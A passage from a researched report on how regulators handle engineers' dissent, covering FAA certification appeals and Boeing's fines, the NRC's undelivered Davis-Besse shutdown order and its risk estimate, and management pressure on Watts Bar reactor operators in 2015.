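If each step takes the full time allowed, a proposal reaches the Associate Administrator 36 business days, or about seven weeks, after the appeal arrives. Panel members need technical expertise and must have had no direct part in the decision or earlier attempts to resolve the dispute. The person who made the decision has five business days to respond in writing. If the panel cannot agree, it should record the majority's and the minority's reasons.

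The Associate Administrator must then issue a written decision that "states the grounds". Either side can ask the FAA's Administrator for a final review, but the Administrator may decline, and no court can review the result. Congress also asked for a yearly summary of every resolved appeal, at first until 2025 and now until 2028. These summaries should show whether engineers use the process and whether they ever win.

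The Act limits private lobbying during an appeal mainly through disclosure. Senior FAA officials may discuss the case privately with the manufacturer's representatives only if they disclose the conversation, and the written decision must record when it took place, what it was about and who took part. Requests for a progress report are exempt. If the panel meets the manufacturer, another FAA employee must attend and write a summary.

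The Act also requires "automatic elevation" of an issue to managers on both sides when the FAA and the manufacturer miss a date they agreed for one of the main steps of a certification. Missing the date does not approve the design, but it moves the dispute away from the specialists, so a manufacturer that expects managers to be more sympathetic has a reason to delay until the date passes.

### Would it have changed the earlier decisions?

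The 737 MAX panel would probably have had more influence under this process. The order requires a panel to compare the safety of the disputed decision with that of reversing it and of any other obvious alternative. A manager could hardly answer that just by saying that the FAA had followed its procedures. But the new panels, like the old one, can only advise. An Associate Administrator who disagreed with all 18 officials could still approve the design if the written decision gave a reason.

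Under the order, Boeing's appeal over the copper foil would have been slower, and the experts who rejected the change would have had a right to reply. The order also tries to address production pressure by requiring the panel to determine whether anyone "explicitly considered" reasons other than safety and compliance, such as cost or delivery schedule, in the decision under appeal.

This test has two weaknesses. People under pressure rarely write down that the schedule persuaded them, and they may not know that it did. The test also applies only to the decision under appeal, which is the specialists' refusal when Boeing appeals. In the 787 dispute, the panel would have asked whether the specialists who rejected the change had been thinking about deliveries, which nobody had suggested. It would have asked the same about the managers who reversed them only if a specialist had then appealed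 against the approval.

The order forbids FAA employees and designees to discourage appeals or to punish anyone for taking part in one. This protects engineers from open retaliation, but it is less likely to help those who worry about a future promotion, because the panel members and the people who decide all work for the same agency.

### The ban on interference

Congress also tried to protect the delegated employees inside the companies. *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars supervisors at manufacturers of large passenger or cargo aircraft from interfering with a delegated employee's work for the FAA. Supervisors who do so may face a civil penalty. Interference includes "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassing, berating or threatening the employee, if a reasonable observer would take it as an attempt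 at improper influence. It also includes other work or activities that conflict with the employee's duties for the FAA.

The first part of the definition would not cover a lot of ordinary pressure. Mason's remark to Lund about hats helped reverse Thiokol's advice against launching Challenger, but few people would call it harassment, beratement or a threat. A manager who mentions every morning that a customer is waiting might also stay within the law.

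Employees must report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and sends its findings to the FAA. The FAA therefore learns of a case along with the company's explanation of it. An office run by Boeing may not reassure the 29% of respondents in the company's 2016 survey who feared the consequences if they reported pressure.

### The fine of September 2025

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA (2025) proposed fines totalling $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency said it had found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing and a supplier, and that Boeing had presented two aircraft for certification that were not airworthy.

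One allegation resembled the interference that Congress had tried to prevent. The FAA found that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA did not announce whether the member gave in or whether that employee was a supervisor. The ban on interference would not have applied to an employee who was not a supervisor, although the FAA could still penalize the company under its other powers.

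The FAA had penalized Boeing over similar conduct before. In August 2020, it proposed $1.25 million in penalties, partly over allegations that managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on delegated employees (FAA 2020). Around the end of that year, Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million. According to the FAA, $5.4 million of this was because Boeing had missed targets under a 2015 settlement and some managers had not given enough priority to the rules.

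Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations* reports that Boeing responded to the 2025 fines by saying it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen its safety culture. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, in Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had earlier called the fine inadequate because Boeing could absorb it as "the cost of doing business".

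Boeing's $3.1 million fine was a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX, though the FAA said it was the most the law allowed. The FAA's restrictions on production probably mattered more to Boeing. After the blowout, the agency limited the company to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025. It also restricted Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. In July 2026, after what the agency described as months of data and safety reviews, it let Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *波音今年已向FAA支付310万美元罚款，涉及多项安全违规* (2026).

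### Appeals against emergency orders

Any government order to stop, whether it grounds an airline or, as in June 2026, withdraws an AI company's models, raises the question of whether the order stays in force during an appeal. Aviation law settles this question for cases where the FAA suspends or revokes an existing certificate, such as a pilot's licence or an airline's permission to operate.

Except in an emergency, *49 USC 44709* requires the FAA to let a certificate holder answer the charges before the agency acts. The holder can appeal the FAA's order to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and also investigates accidents. An appeal normally suspends the order, but an emergency order takes effect at once and stays in force unless the NTSB finds that no emergency requires it.

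A certificate holder can challenge both the immediate effect of an FAA emergency order and the order itself. The holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to argue that it should not apply immediately, and the NTSB has five days to rule on that. The appeal against the order itself is due within ten days, and the NTSB must decide it within 60 days of filing. The holder can therefore find out quickly whether the order will stay in effect during the appeal, and the NTSB has more time to decide whether the order was right.

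| | Certification finding | FAA emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | FAA employees, then FAA leaders | NTSB |
| Time to appeal | 10 business days | 10 days, or 48 hours to dispute the emergency |
| Time to decide | About 7 weeks to reach the Associate Administrator | 60 days, or 5 days on the emergency |
| Test | Was the decision erroneous or inconsistent with the rules? | Do safety and the public interest require the order? |
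| During the appeal | The Act does not suspend the decision | The order stays in force unless the NTSB finds no emergency |
| Court review | No | Yes |

In an appeal to the NTSB, the FAA has to prove its case, and the NTSB does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. Pilots get this extra protection because losing a licence may mean losing an income, and a mistaken emergency order can keep a pilot out of work for two months even if the appeal succeeds. A manufacturer waiting for approval of a new design, by contrast, has not yet lost anything it was entitled to.

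The comparison is less favourable to an FAA engineer who appeals because managers have approved a design the engineer considers unsafe. The Act's appeal provisions do not suspend the approval during the appeal, and the engineer cannot request an equivalent of the five-day ruling. In a dispute like the one over the copper foil, Boeing could deliver the aircraft before the panel reached a decision.

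## Davis-Besse, 2001: a reactor shutdown order that was never issued

In both disputes over Boeing's aircraft, managers at the regulator overruled specialists who had objected. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, specialists and managers at first agreed that the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio should shut down. By 21 November 2001 the NRC had finished an order to shut it down. About a week later, instead of issuing the order, it accepted a later shutdown date. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid to a thin inner lining.

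The fullest account is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Three professors of nuclear engineering checked the NRC's calculations for the GAO.

### The deadline and the draft order

In a reactor like Davis-Besse, water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch carries heat away from the fuel. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor vessel has a steel lid 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through the lid, and most of them held the control rods. If a crack runs far enough around a nozzle, the pressure can snap the nozzle off and drive it out of the lid, and cooling water escapes through the hole. Emergency pumps should then keep the fuel cool, but if they fail, the fuel can melt.

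In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found two nozzles with cracks running nearly halfway around them (about 165 degrees). Operators of US reactors of this type had previously reported only lengthwise cracks, which are less likely to break a nozzle off. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait.

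Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. It cited its own inspections, but these had covered fewer nozzles each time: 65 in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Boric acid deposits hid the rest, and FirstEnergy said the acid had leaked from other equipment. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had turned out to have cracked, leaking nozzles.

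On 21 November, the NRC's senior staff official, William Travers, sent the five commissioners a draft order titled *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. The order would have closed the plant by 31 December and kept it closed until FirstEnergy had inspected every nozzle and NRC staff had accepted the results. FirstEnergy could have requested a hearing within 20 days, but, as with an FAA emergency order, the request would not have suspended the shutdown. The company would have had to state its objections in writing and under oath.

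The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after it found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

### What might persuade the NRC?

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade it not to issue the order. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned, and to take some extra precautions until then. The NRC formally accepted the offer on 4 December.

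FirstEnergy therefore never had to appeal. A hearing would have produced sworn statements and a reasoned ruling, but the negotiation left few records. GAO found no minutes of the meeting where the NRC made its decision, although NRC guidance called for them. The NRC promised to send FirstEnergy a written assessment soon but took a year to do so.

*Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a July 2002 report by critics of the NRC, lists the benefits FirstEnergy claimed for three of its compensating measures and quotes internal NRC emails about two of them.

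| Compensating measure | Claimed cut in the risk of core damage from a nozzle crack | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F | 16% | Over two months, a crack would grow less than 2 degrees less far around the nozzle |
| Name an operator to switch over the emergency cooling | 17% | The operator also had normal duties, and the whole control-room crew would already be watching for the switch |
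| Postpone maintenance on the emergency pumps | 17% | Plant owners usually argued that doing this maintenance while the reactor ran was safe |

One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature could hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. NRC staff had a higher opinion of the plan to name an operator, but they believed FirstEnergy would assign someone to that task alone. They learned otherwise only after agreeing to the delay. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, later said that the agency had quickly cleared up the misunderstanding and that it had not affected the risk assessment.

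The earlier date did more for safety than the precautions. It cut the extra running time from 90 days to 47, which roughly halved the exposure without relying on an estimate of how well an operator would perform. But the precautions made the agreement look like a safety plan. GAO found no formal analysis of how the precautions affected any of the NRC's five safety principles, which include keeping adequate safety margins and monitoring the danger. Two days after the meeting that settled the matter, NRC staff told the commissioners' assistants in a briefing that it was likely that the plant was breaking current regulations and that its safety margins had shrunk.

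Negotiating under threat of an order did work at other plants. The NRC had considered ordering two Dominion Energy reactors to shut down, and the company shut both for inspection before the deadline. The NRC let a reactor at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan run until January because it had been off for about a month that autumn, and cracks grow with operating time.

### The hole in the vessel head

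After the February shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles. On 7 March they found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of them. Leaking acid had dissolved the full six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining, nominally three-sixteenths of an inch thick, still held back the water there. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged and started to crack.

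The corrosion had been going on for at least four years. NRC inspectors had seen some of the signs, including a photograph of rust-coloured streaks on the lid, but did not recognize what they meant. In May 2004 the agency estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months if the plant had not shut down. If so, it would probably have survived until FirstEnergy's original shutdown date six weeks later, though perhaps not by much. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

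FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a federal criminal case, and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had done so knowingly.

Meserve argued that it was unfair to judge the NRC's decision by a hole that nobody on its staff knew about. The cracks were about as bad as staff had predicted, and no nozzle was about to break off. His argument is a fair defence of the forecast about nozzles but a weaker defence of the delay, because people also inspect equipment to find problems they have not thought of. The NRC had asked for this inspection because of the danger from cracked nozzles, and the inspection uncovered the hole, which was more dangerous.

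### The risk estimate

The NRC estimated the risk of waiting by multiplying the frequency of a nozzle breaking off and causing a leak by the probability that such a leak would damage the reactor core. It put the frequency at 2×10⁻² per year, or 1 in 50, and used FirstEnergy's figure for the probability, 2.7×10⁻³, or about 1 in 370.

2×10⁻² × 2.7×10⁻³ = 5.4×10⁻⁵ per year

That is about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to order a shutdown, so it used its guidance for changes to a plant's licence, under which it would generally refuse any change that added 1×10⁻⁵ per year or more to the risk of core damage. The estimated increase was more than five times that threshold and roughly equal to the plant's existing risk.

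For the seven weeks of extra operation, the NRC reported a probability of 5×10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. GAO explains this figure in two ways. A footnote says that the NRC counted seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4×10⁻⁶, and then rounded down "to account for uncertainties". The professors' appendix says that the NRC used 0.13 of a year, got 7×10⁻⁶ and rounded that to 5×10⁻⁶. From 31 December to 16 February is 47 days, so the fraction in the appendix is the right one:

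5.4×10⁻⁵ × 47/365 ≈ 7×10⁻⁶

The correct result is about 1 in 144,000, so the reported figure was nearly 30% too low. The risk was rounded down to allow for uncertainty, which would normally be a reason to round it up.

An earlier adjustment had a larger effect. NRC staff first calculated a nozzle-failure frequency of 3.4×10⁻² per year, which one of them then lowered to 2×10⁻² as a "best estimate". Without either adjustment, the seven-week risk would have been about 1.2×10⁻⁵, more than twice what the NRC reported. But even the lowered frequency was almost eight times FirstEnergy's estimate, because the NRC gave the company little credit for its past inspections.

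NRC officials said the estimated risk was acceptable because the delay was short. They also said the agency had accepted much higher risks at other plants. The NRC can lawfully grant reactors temporary relief from some limits, and it does so. In February 2004 the agency added that if the risk was 5.4×10⁻⁵ per year for seven weeks and zero for the rest of the year, the annual average was below the guideline. GAO's consultants compared this to a motorist who drives at 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10. GAO found no sign that anyone had made this calculation in 2001.

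These figures look more precise than they are. In its 30 November briefing, the staff estimated the added risk at between 1.1×10⁻⁶ and 1.3×10⁻⁴ per year, which ranges from well within the guideline to 13 times the guideline. None of the calculations included corrosion of the lid.

### A show of hands

Brian Sheron, the NRC manager who led the decision, is named on the sign-off sheet for the shutdown order in Collins's *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*. On 28 November he called a meeting of managers and technical staff. After a discussion, he asked whether the staff could accept an extension to 16 February, and three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until that date, and nobody did. The NRC accepted the extension.

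The two questions put the burden of proof on different people. Someone who does not know whether a reactor is safe can honestly refuse an extension and also decline to call the reactor unsafe. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal of the burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

Steven Long, a risk analyst at the NRC, was one of the three. He described the meeting to the commissioners in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003). Managers outnumbered technical reviewers in the room, although the office as a whole had more reviewers than managers. On the first question, the managers opposed the order and the reviewers supported it. Long thought the show of hands was a quick survey and expected the managers to weigh everyone's reasons afterwards. On the second question, he agreed that the plant was unlikely to lose a nozzle by 16 February.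 He did not agree that this meant there was no significant safety concern, although the NRC's Inspector General later reported it that way and Meserve repeated the claim.

### Why the model could not replace the inspection

Long objected to how the NRC had reached its decision, especially its use of a risk model to postpone the inspection whose results the model needed. He did not say that the decision itself was wrong.

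American engineers had known about cracks around these nozzles for less than a year. The NRC's model relied on averages from laboratory tests and on data from other plants, so it could not identify which reactor, if any, was close to losing a nozzle. Only inspections could do that. But because the model's risk estimate was fairly low, managers used it to argue that the inspection was less urgent. An inspection is especially valuable when a model is this uncertain, so the uncertainty should have been a reason to inspect sooner.

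FirstEnergy had left four nozzles at the centre of the lid out of its analysis because it considered them unlikely to crack. The inspection showed that all three cracked nozzles were among those four.

Long also worked out how much risk the NRC's reasoning would tolerate. The agency had no numerical limit for "adequate protection" of the public, but it had let reactors run with estimated core-damage risks above 1×10⁻⁴ per year. The United States had 69 reactors of this type. If two of them lost a nozzle every year, the average added risk would be

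2/69 × 2.7×10⁻³ ≈ 7.8×10⁻⁵ per year

which is still below 1×10⁻⁴. NRC regulations, however, required an "extremely low probability" of a rupture, and two a year is hardly that.

He also found it illogical to argue that the delay was short. If the risk from 47 extra days had to fit within the guideline, so did the risk from the 150 days between the NRC's request in August and the end of December. At the NRC's estimated rate, the risk over those 150 days was about 2.2×10⁻⁵, three times the risk over the 47 days. The analysis could not justify waiting until December, let alone February.

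The December date was easy to attack because the NRC had not based it on a risk calculation. The agency chose 31 December partly because few contractors could do the inspections, and partly because some plants already planned to shut down by then. FirstEnergy could ask why that day was safer than any later one, and NRC staff had no good answer. A deadline set for practical reasons can be sound, but the NRC needed to say in advance what evidence would justify missing it.

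Some managers also believed that the law required more evidence. The plant's licence forbade any leak through the nozzles, and Sheron thought the NRC could not enforce that rule without finding an actual leak. GAO called this a Catch-22, because only a shutdown could provide the proof. The Inspector General found that the NRC seemed to demand "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Meserve denied this, saying that the draft order relied mainly on a potentially hazardous condition and that the NRC did not have to prove a leak to issue it. He was right about the order, which makes the managers' worry about proof harder to understand.

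Long answered that an order to inspect is a demand for information, and a regulator should not need the information before asking for it. Taken too far, this argument would let a regulator close any plant by citing its own ignorance. But Long also knew that all the similar plants were leaking, that the required inspections could not detect such leaks, and that the cracks at Oconee had reached about half the size that would break off a nozzle.

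### Was money the reason?

The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He noted that the NRC had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. Bell also reported that Samuel Collins, the head of the reactor office, said he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it.

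Meserve rejected both findings on behalf of all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He wrote that the NRC considered costs only once it was satisfied about safety, and that the staff had agreed unanimously that the plant could run until February. The NRC's August request had allowed owners to justify a later date. No senior official remembered Collins expressing such doubts, and Meserve was sure that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not made its case.

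GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the agency's position. Several staff members told GAO's consultants that industry, Congress and the commissioners wanted plants to keep running, but nobody could say how much this had affected the decision. Meserve relied on the unanimous second show of hands, but Long, who took part, disputed his reading of it. Long's objection weakens the rebuttal but does not prove that financial concerns determined the decision. Managers may have sincerely believed that a seven-week delay made little difference.

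FirstEnergy's motives are clearer. The company had told the NRC that an early shutdown could be expensive and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. FirstEnergy's own investigation later concluded that plant managers had put too much emphasis on production, and ten managers and executives left.

### Two channels for dissent

The NRC now has two formal channels for employees who disagree with a decision. The first, *non-concurrence*, applies while a document is still a draft. An employee can refuse to sign off and write down the reasons, and managers have to respond in writing before the document goes out. The agency introduced this channel a few years after Davis-Besse.

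An employee can file a *differing professional opinion* to challenge a position that the agency has already adopted. A panel reviews the opinion, including someone from a list the employee suggests, and a senior manager then decides. The employee can appeal to a higher official. An earlier version of this process existed in 2001.

Non-concurrence might have helped Long more. He could have used it against the 4 December letter accepting FirstEnergy's offer, and managers would have had to answer his argument about the model before sending the letter. They could still have let the plant run, but they could not easily have described the staff as unanimous. Instead, the commissioners received his memo a year after the reactor had shut down. A differing professional opinion often takes months, and the plant had only about ten weeks left to run. Filing one does not suspend the decision, so an NRC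 employee, like an FAA engineer who appeals against the approval of an aircraft, may win after the risk has passed.

### Guidance and reform since 2004

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how much weight to give each safety factor and what standard of evidence to apply. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones after consulting experts.

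The NRC's reactor office later wrote an instruction, LIC-504, for urgent safety questions that the ordinary rules do not settle. Staff who use it compare the options, which can include a shutdown, and record the reasons for their choice. This addresses the missing paperwork at Davis-Besse, but it falls short of what GAO asked for because staff still weigh the options largely by judgement.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. It gave the agency 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations and limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months. It also required the NRC to revise its oversight of operating reactors to reduce "unnecessary burdens", much the same goal that the Inspector General had cited in 2002. The order called for cutting the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to the minimum the law requires.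 In 2002 that committee had repeatedly criticized NRC staff for failing to analyse the uncertainty in their estimate for Davis-Besse.

The executive order does not mention LIC-504 or either channel for dissent, and it is unclear whether the NRC has changed them since. Fixed deadlines could discourage people from using them, because a manager with a date to meet has more reason to see a written objection as a delay. The NRC has given the reform high priority. During a lapse in government funding, it said in a notice on its web page about Davis-Besse, *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002*, that the agency was shut but would continue critical health and safety work and work under the executive order.

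## Watts Bar, 2015: reactor operators urged to continue

The Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the federal government. On 11 November 2015, the plant's control-room crew wanted to wait for a valve repair before heating the reactor any further. The shift manager agreed with them at first, but gave in to pressure from other managers in less than a day. The crew then lost control of the water level in an important tank for more than an hour.

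The fullest account is the NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations* (2020), a letter of preliminary findings. The NRC later dropped several of its accusations, but TVA did not dispute the basic sequence of events.

### Why the crew wanted to wait

Water expands as it heats. In a reactor like the one at Watts Bar, the cooling water fills a closed loop, and the only room for it to expand is in the *pressurizer*, a tank of water with a cushion of steam at the top. If water fills the tank, the cushion is gone, and a little extra heat can make the pressure jump. Operators therefore drain some water from the loop while they heat the reactor. This draining is called *letdown*.

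Watts Bar had three ways of doing this, and that morning each had a drawback.

| Drain | State on 11 November |
|---|---|
| Normal letdown | Closed while workers repaired a valve |
| Letdown through the residual heat removal (RHR) system, which cools the reactor during a shutdown | Working, but the crew had to close it before the next stage of the startup |
| Excess letdown, a small backup line | Working, but nobody knew how much it would drain at low pressure |

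If the crew started the next stage before the repair was finished, they would have only the backup line. None of them had heated the reactor that way or trained to do so.

### From refusal to recovery

The night shift had kept the reactor at or below 200°F because normal letdown was closed, and the night shift manager explained this at the handover. At 9:38 a.m. the day shift manager approved heating past 200°F, with the residual heat removal (RHR) system still draining water. The next step was to close the RHR drain. None of the crew thought this was a good idea, and they told the shift manager, who also had doubts.

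The pressure to continue came from the outage control centre (OCC), which ran the schedule while the plant was shut down. The Operations Director, who was working there, later told investigators that "the whole OCC team was pushing to move forward". He also said that the plant manager and the site vice president knew about the plan and supported it.

An employee saw the Operations Director tell the shift manager that he wanted the RHR system out of service as soon as possible. The shift manager replied that he did not want to do that until normal letdown was back. The Operations Director challenged him, and the shift manager eventually told the crew to go ahead.

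With only the backup line draining, the water level in the pressurizer rose from about 45% to 79% in 80 minutes. The operators tried to slow the rise by drawing steam from the steam generators and sending less sealing water to the coolant pumps, but neither worked. At 2:19 p.m. they reopened the RHR drain, and the level soon returned to normal without having reached the high-level alarm. If the rise had continued at its average rate, the gauge would have read 100% about 50 minutes later.

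The outage centre could argue that this was a reasonable experiment, because the crew could return to the RHR drain if the backup line was too small. They did return to it, and it worked, but they had no approved plan for doing so and skipped the step of starting the RHR pump first. The shift manager said he had kept the pump off to prevent the reactor from cooling below 200°F, which would have set the startup back a stage. He acknowledged that returning to the earlier stage would not have affected safety.

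The Operations Director later admitted that heating the reactor on the backup line was "not the safest path" and that he had not seen anyone do it in 15 outages. Waiting would have taken at most six hours. The crew ended up waiting for the valve anyway and continued the startup later that day.

That afternoon the shift manager emailed colleagues: "Never let anyone talk you into removing RHR from service without normal letdown". He joked that he had only just avoided an "all-expense paid trip to Atlanta", where the NRC has its regional office.

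### The operator's authority to stop

The shift manager had all the formal authority he needed to refuse. His NRC licence as a senior reactor operator made him responsible for directing the reactor's operation. Under TVA's own procedure, operators were to "stop when unsure" and not let production or cost override safety. Ahluwalia, the first officer at Mangalore, would have needed something like the two-challenge rule to take control from his captain, but the shift manager already had control. Formally, his refusal was a hard stop. But a senior manager in his own department, backed by the two most powerful people at the plant, was asking him to lift it.

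Managers had also reversed the burden of proof. Numerous operators told investigators that in late 2015, senior managers expected the control room to show that an operation was unsafe or against procedure before stopping or delaying it. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) attributes the plant's weak decision-making in this period directly to the site vice president and the plant manager. Not knowing how much the backup line could drain was a reason to stop under the written rule, but the managers' rule favored going ahead because the crew could not prove that the line was too small. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand for proof the night before the Challenger launch.

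### Weakening the stop on paper

A separate safety stop should have kept the reactor below 200°F. When workers closed the valve for repair shortly after midnight, the plant issued a formal restriction against heating the reactor past that temperature until they had finished. The startup procedure included a step for checking that no such restriction was in force. Someone marked the step "N/A" (not applicable) without an explanation or an independent check. The shift manager initialled a later step to confirm that nothing prevented the startup from continuing.

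The NRC at first suspected that this was deliberate, but its *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations*, published in November 2020, attributed the mistake to personnel error. Even if the mistake was honest, the check was weak, because one person could cancel it by writing "N/A". TVA later questioned its shift managers about their use of "N/A" and changed its procedures for tracking such restrictions.

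Two days before the startup problem, a manager had removed another obstacle by having the procedure changed. The schedule for 9 November had the crew forming the steam cushion in the pressurizer. The procedure required them to *raise* the cooling water to between 135 and 160°F first, but work on the reactor's lid was keeping it at about 111°F. The manager of shift operations had a procedure writer change the instruction to *initiate* heating to that range, so the crew could continue as soon as the water started to warm up.

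TVA's rules allowed quick approval of "minor/editorial" changes if they did not alter a procedure's intent or the order of its steps. This change altered both, so it should have had a fuller safety review. The manager who asked for it also acted as its independent reviewer and gave final approval. He admitted the purpose was to stay on schedule, but maintained he had believed he was following the rules. The procedure writer told investigators that the change "probably did not" count as editorial.

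Rewriting a rule can hide an override better than waiving it does. NASA left a record each time it waived the O-ring constraint, but a Watts Bar crew that followed the edited step would have broken no rule and had nothing to report.

### How the outage centre disappeared from the reports

The control-room logs for 11 November contained no record of the rising water or how the crew stopped it. In December an NRC inspector stationed at the plant asked why the crew had opened and closed the RHR valves. TVA answered in writing that one reason for opening them had been "to allow the repair of a valve", but the repair had begun hours earlier.

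On 18 December the shift manager told NRC investigators that nobody had raised concerns and that the decision had been his own. In an email afterwards, he wrote that senior management had made the decision and that he had not told the NRC this. He also suggested that he feared retaliation.

In January 2016 a TVA team reviewed the event and held both the control room and the outage centre responsible in a draft report. The team's leader sent the draft to the site vice president and the plant manager and asked whether it was "roughly right" or "off track". Both men had taken part in the outage centre's discussions on 11 November. After the three talked by telephone, the criticism of the outage centre was removed. The final version blamed the control room for a risky decision that the outage centre had "not recognized or challenged", without saying that people there had urged the crew to continue.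 TVA gave NRC managers the same explanation on 2 February.

TVA based its remedies on this version of events. That January, it gave all its shift managers an oral examination on making cautious decisions and on their authority to stop when unsure. The examiners included the site vice president and the plant manager.

In March 2020 the NRC listed the written answer, the report and the February presentation as apparent violations. TVA replied that its staff had been forthright and had used the best information they had. In November the NRC decided that none of the three was a violation, but its published summary does not explain why. TVA was therefore not legally liable for leaving out the outage centre. Even so, anyone who relied on the final report would have concluded that the operators, rather than the managers, needed correcting.

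### A chilled work environment

In a *chilled work environment*, employees do not feel free to raise safety concerns because they fear retaliation. The NRC told TVA in a letter of 23 March, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), that the operations department at Watts Bar had become a chilled work environment. The agency had not found any serious safety violations, but it was concerned that people outside the control room had improperly influenced licensed operators and that managers had not acted on earlier warnings.

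TVA had tried to prevent the letter. On 24 February its Inspector General, who investigates the company independently of its managers, briefed the NRC on the problem. The next day TVA decided to set up a review team, whose leader planned to "head off NRC escalated response". On 11 March the team's draft report still described operators as willing to raise concerns. That day the NRC announced that a letter was coming, and the team then rewrote the report to be closer to the NRC's view. The NRC later decided that this had not broken its rules either.

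TVA accepted the finding in its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016). It put a temporary executive at the plant to watch how managers behaved, and sent observers into the control room and the outage centre. It also told staff that operators had "ultimate authority and responsibility to operate the plant safely", which had already been the rule when the shift manager gave in in November 2015.

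### The fine

In November 2020, five years after the event, the NRC cited TVA for five violations and proposed $903,471 in penalties. It also cited two managers and a plant operator individually. TVA contested most of the case, and in July 2021 the NRC cut the total to $303,471.

| Violation | Proposed in 2020 | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead despite uncertainty | No penalty | No penalty |
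| Reopening the RHR drain without starting the pump | $300,000, together with the logs | No penalty; very low safety significance |
| Leaving the event out of the logs | $300,000, together with the pump | No penalty |
| The shift manager's false statements to investigators | $303,471 | $303,471 |
| The "editorial" change to the procedure | $300,000 | No penalty; very low safety significance |

TVA denied the most important violation, arguing that "stop when unsure" was an aspiration that the NRC could not enforce. The NRC replied in its *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response* that the words were part of a written procedure, which its regulations required operators to follow. TVA did not dispute that the other four violations had occurred, but it denied that any except the shift manager's false statements were wilful. The NRC then found too little evidence of deliberate misconduct over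 the pump or the procedure change, and withdrew the fines for both.

The rating of "very low safety significance," which supports TVA's view that the event was minor, covers only the pump and the procedure change. The decision to continue kept a more serious rating, even though the NRC found that none of the violations had caused actual harm. The NRC did not fine TVA for that decision because it gave the company credit for its corrective actions.

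The only remaining fine was therefore for what the shift manager told investigators about a decision his superiors had pressed him to make. That fine gives TVA a reason to make sure its employees tell the NRC the truth, but less reason to stop its managers from pressing them.

### Protection against retaliation

The shift manager feared retaliation. An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits nuclear companies from punishing employees for *protected activity*, which includes reporting a possible violation to the employer or the NRC and refusing to take part in an unlawful practice. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, but a worker who wants a job or lost pay back has to apply to the Department of Labor.

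To prove retaliation, NRC staff must show that protected activity was probably at least part of the reason for the punishment. The company can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

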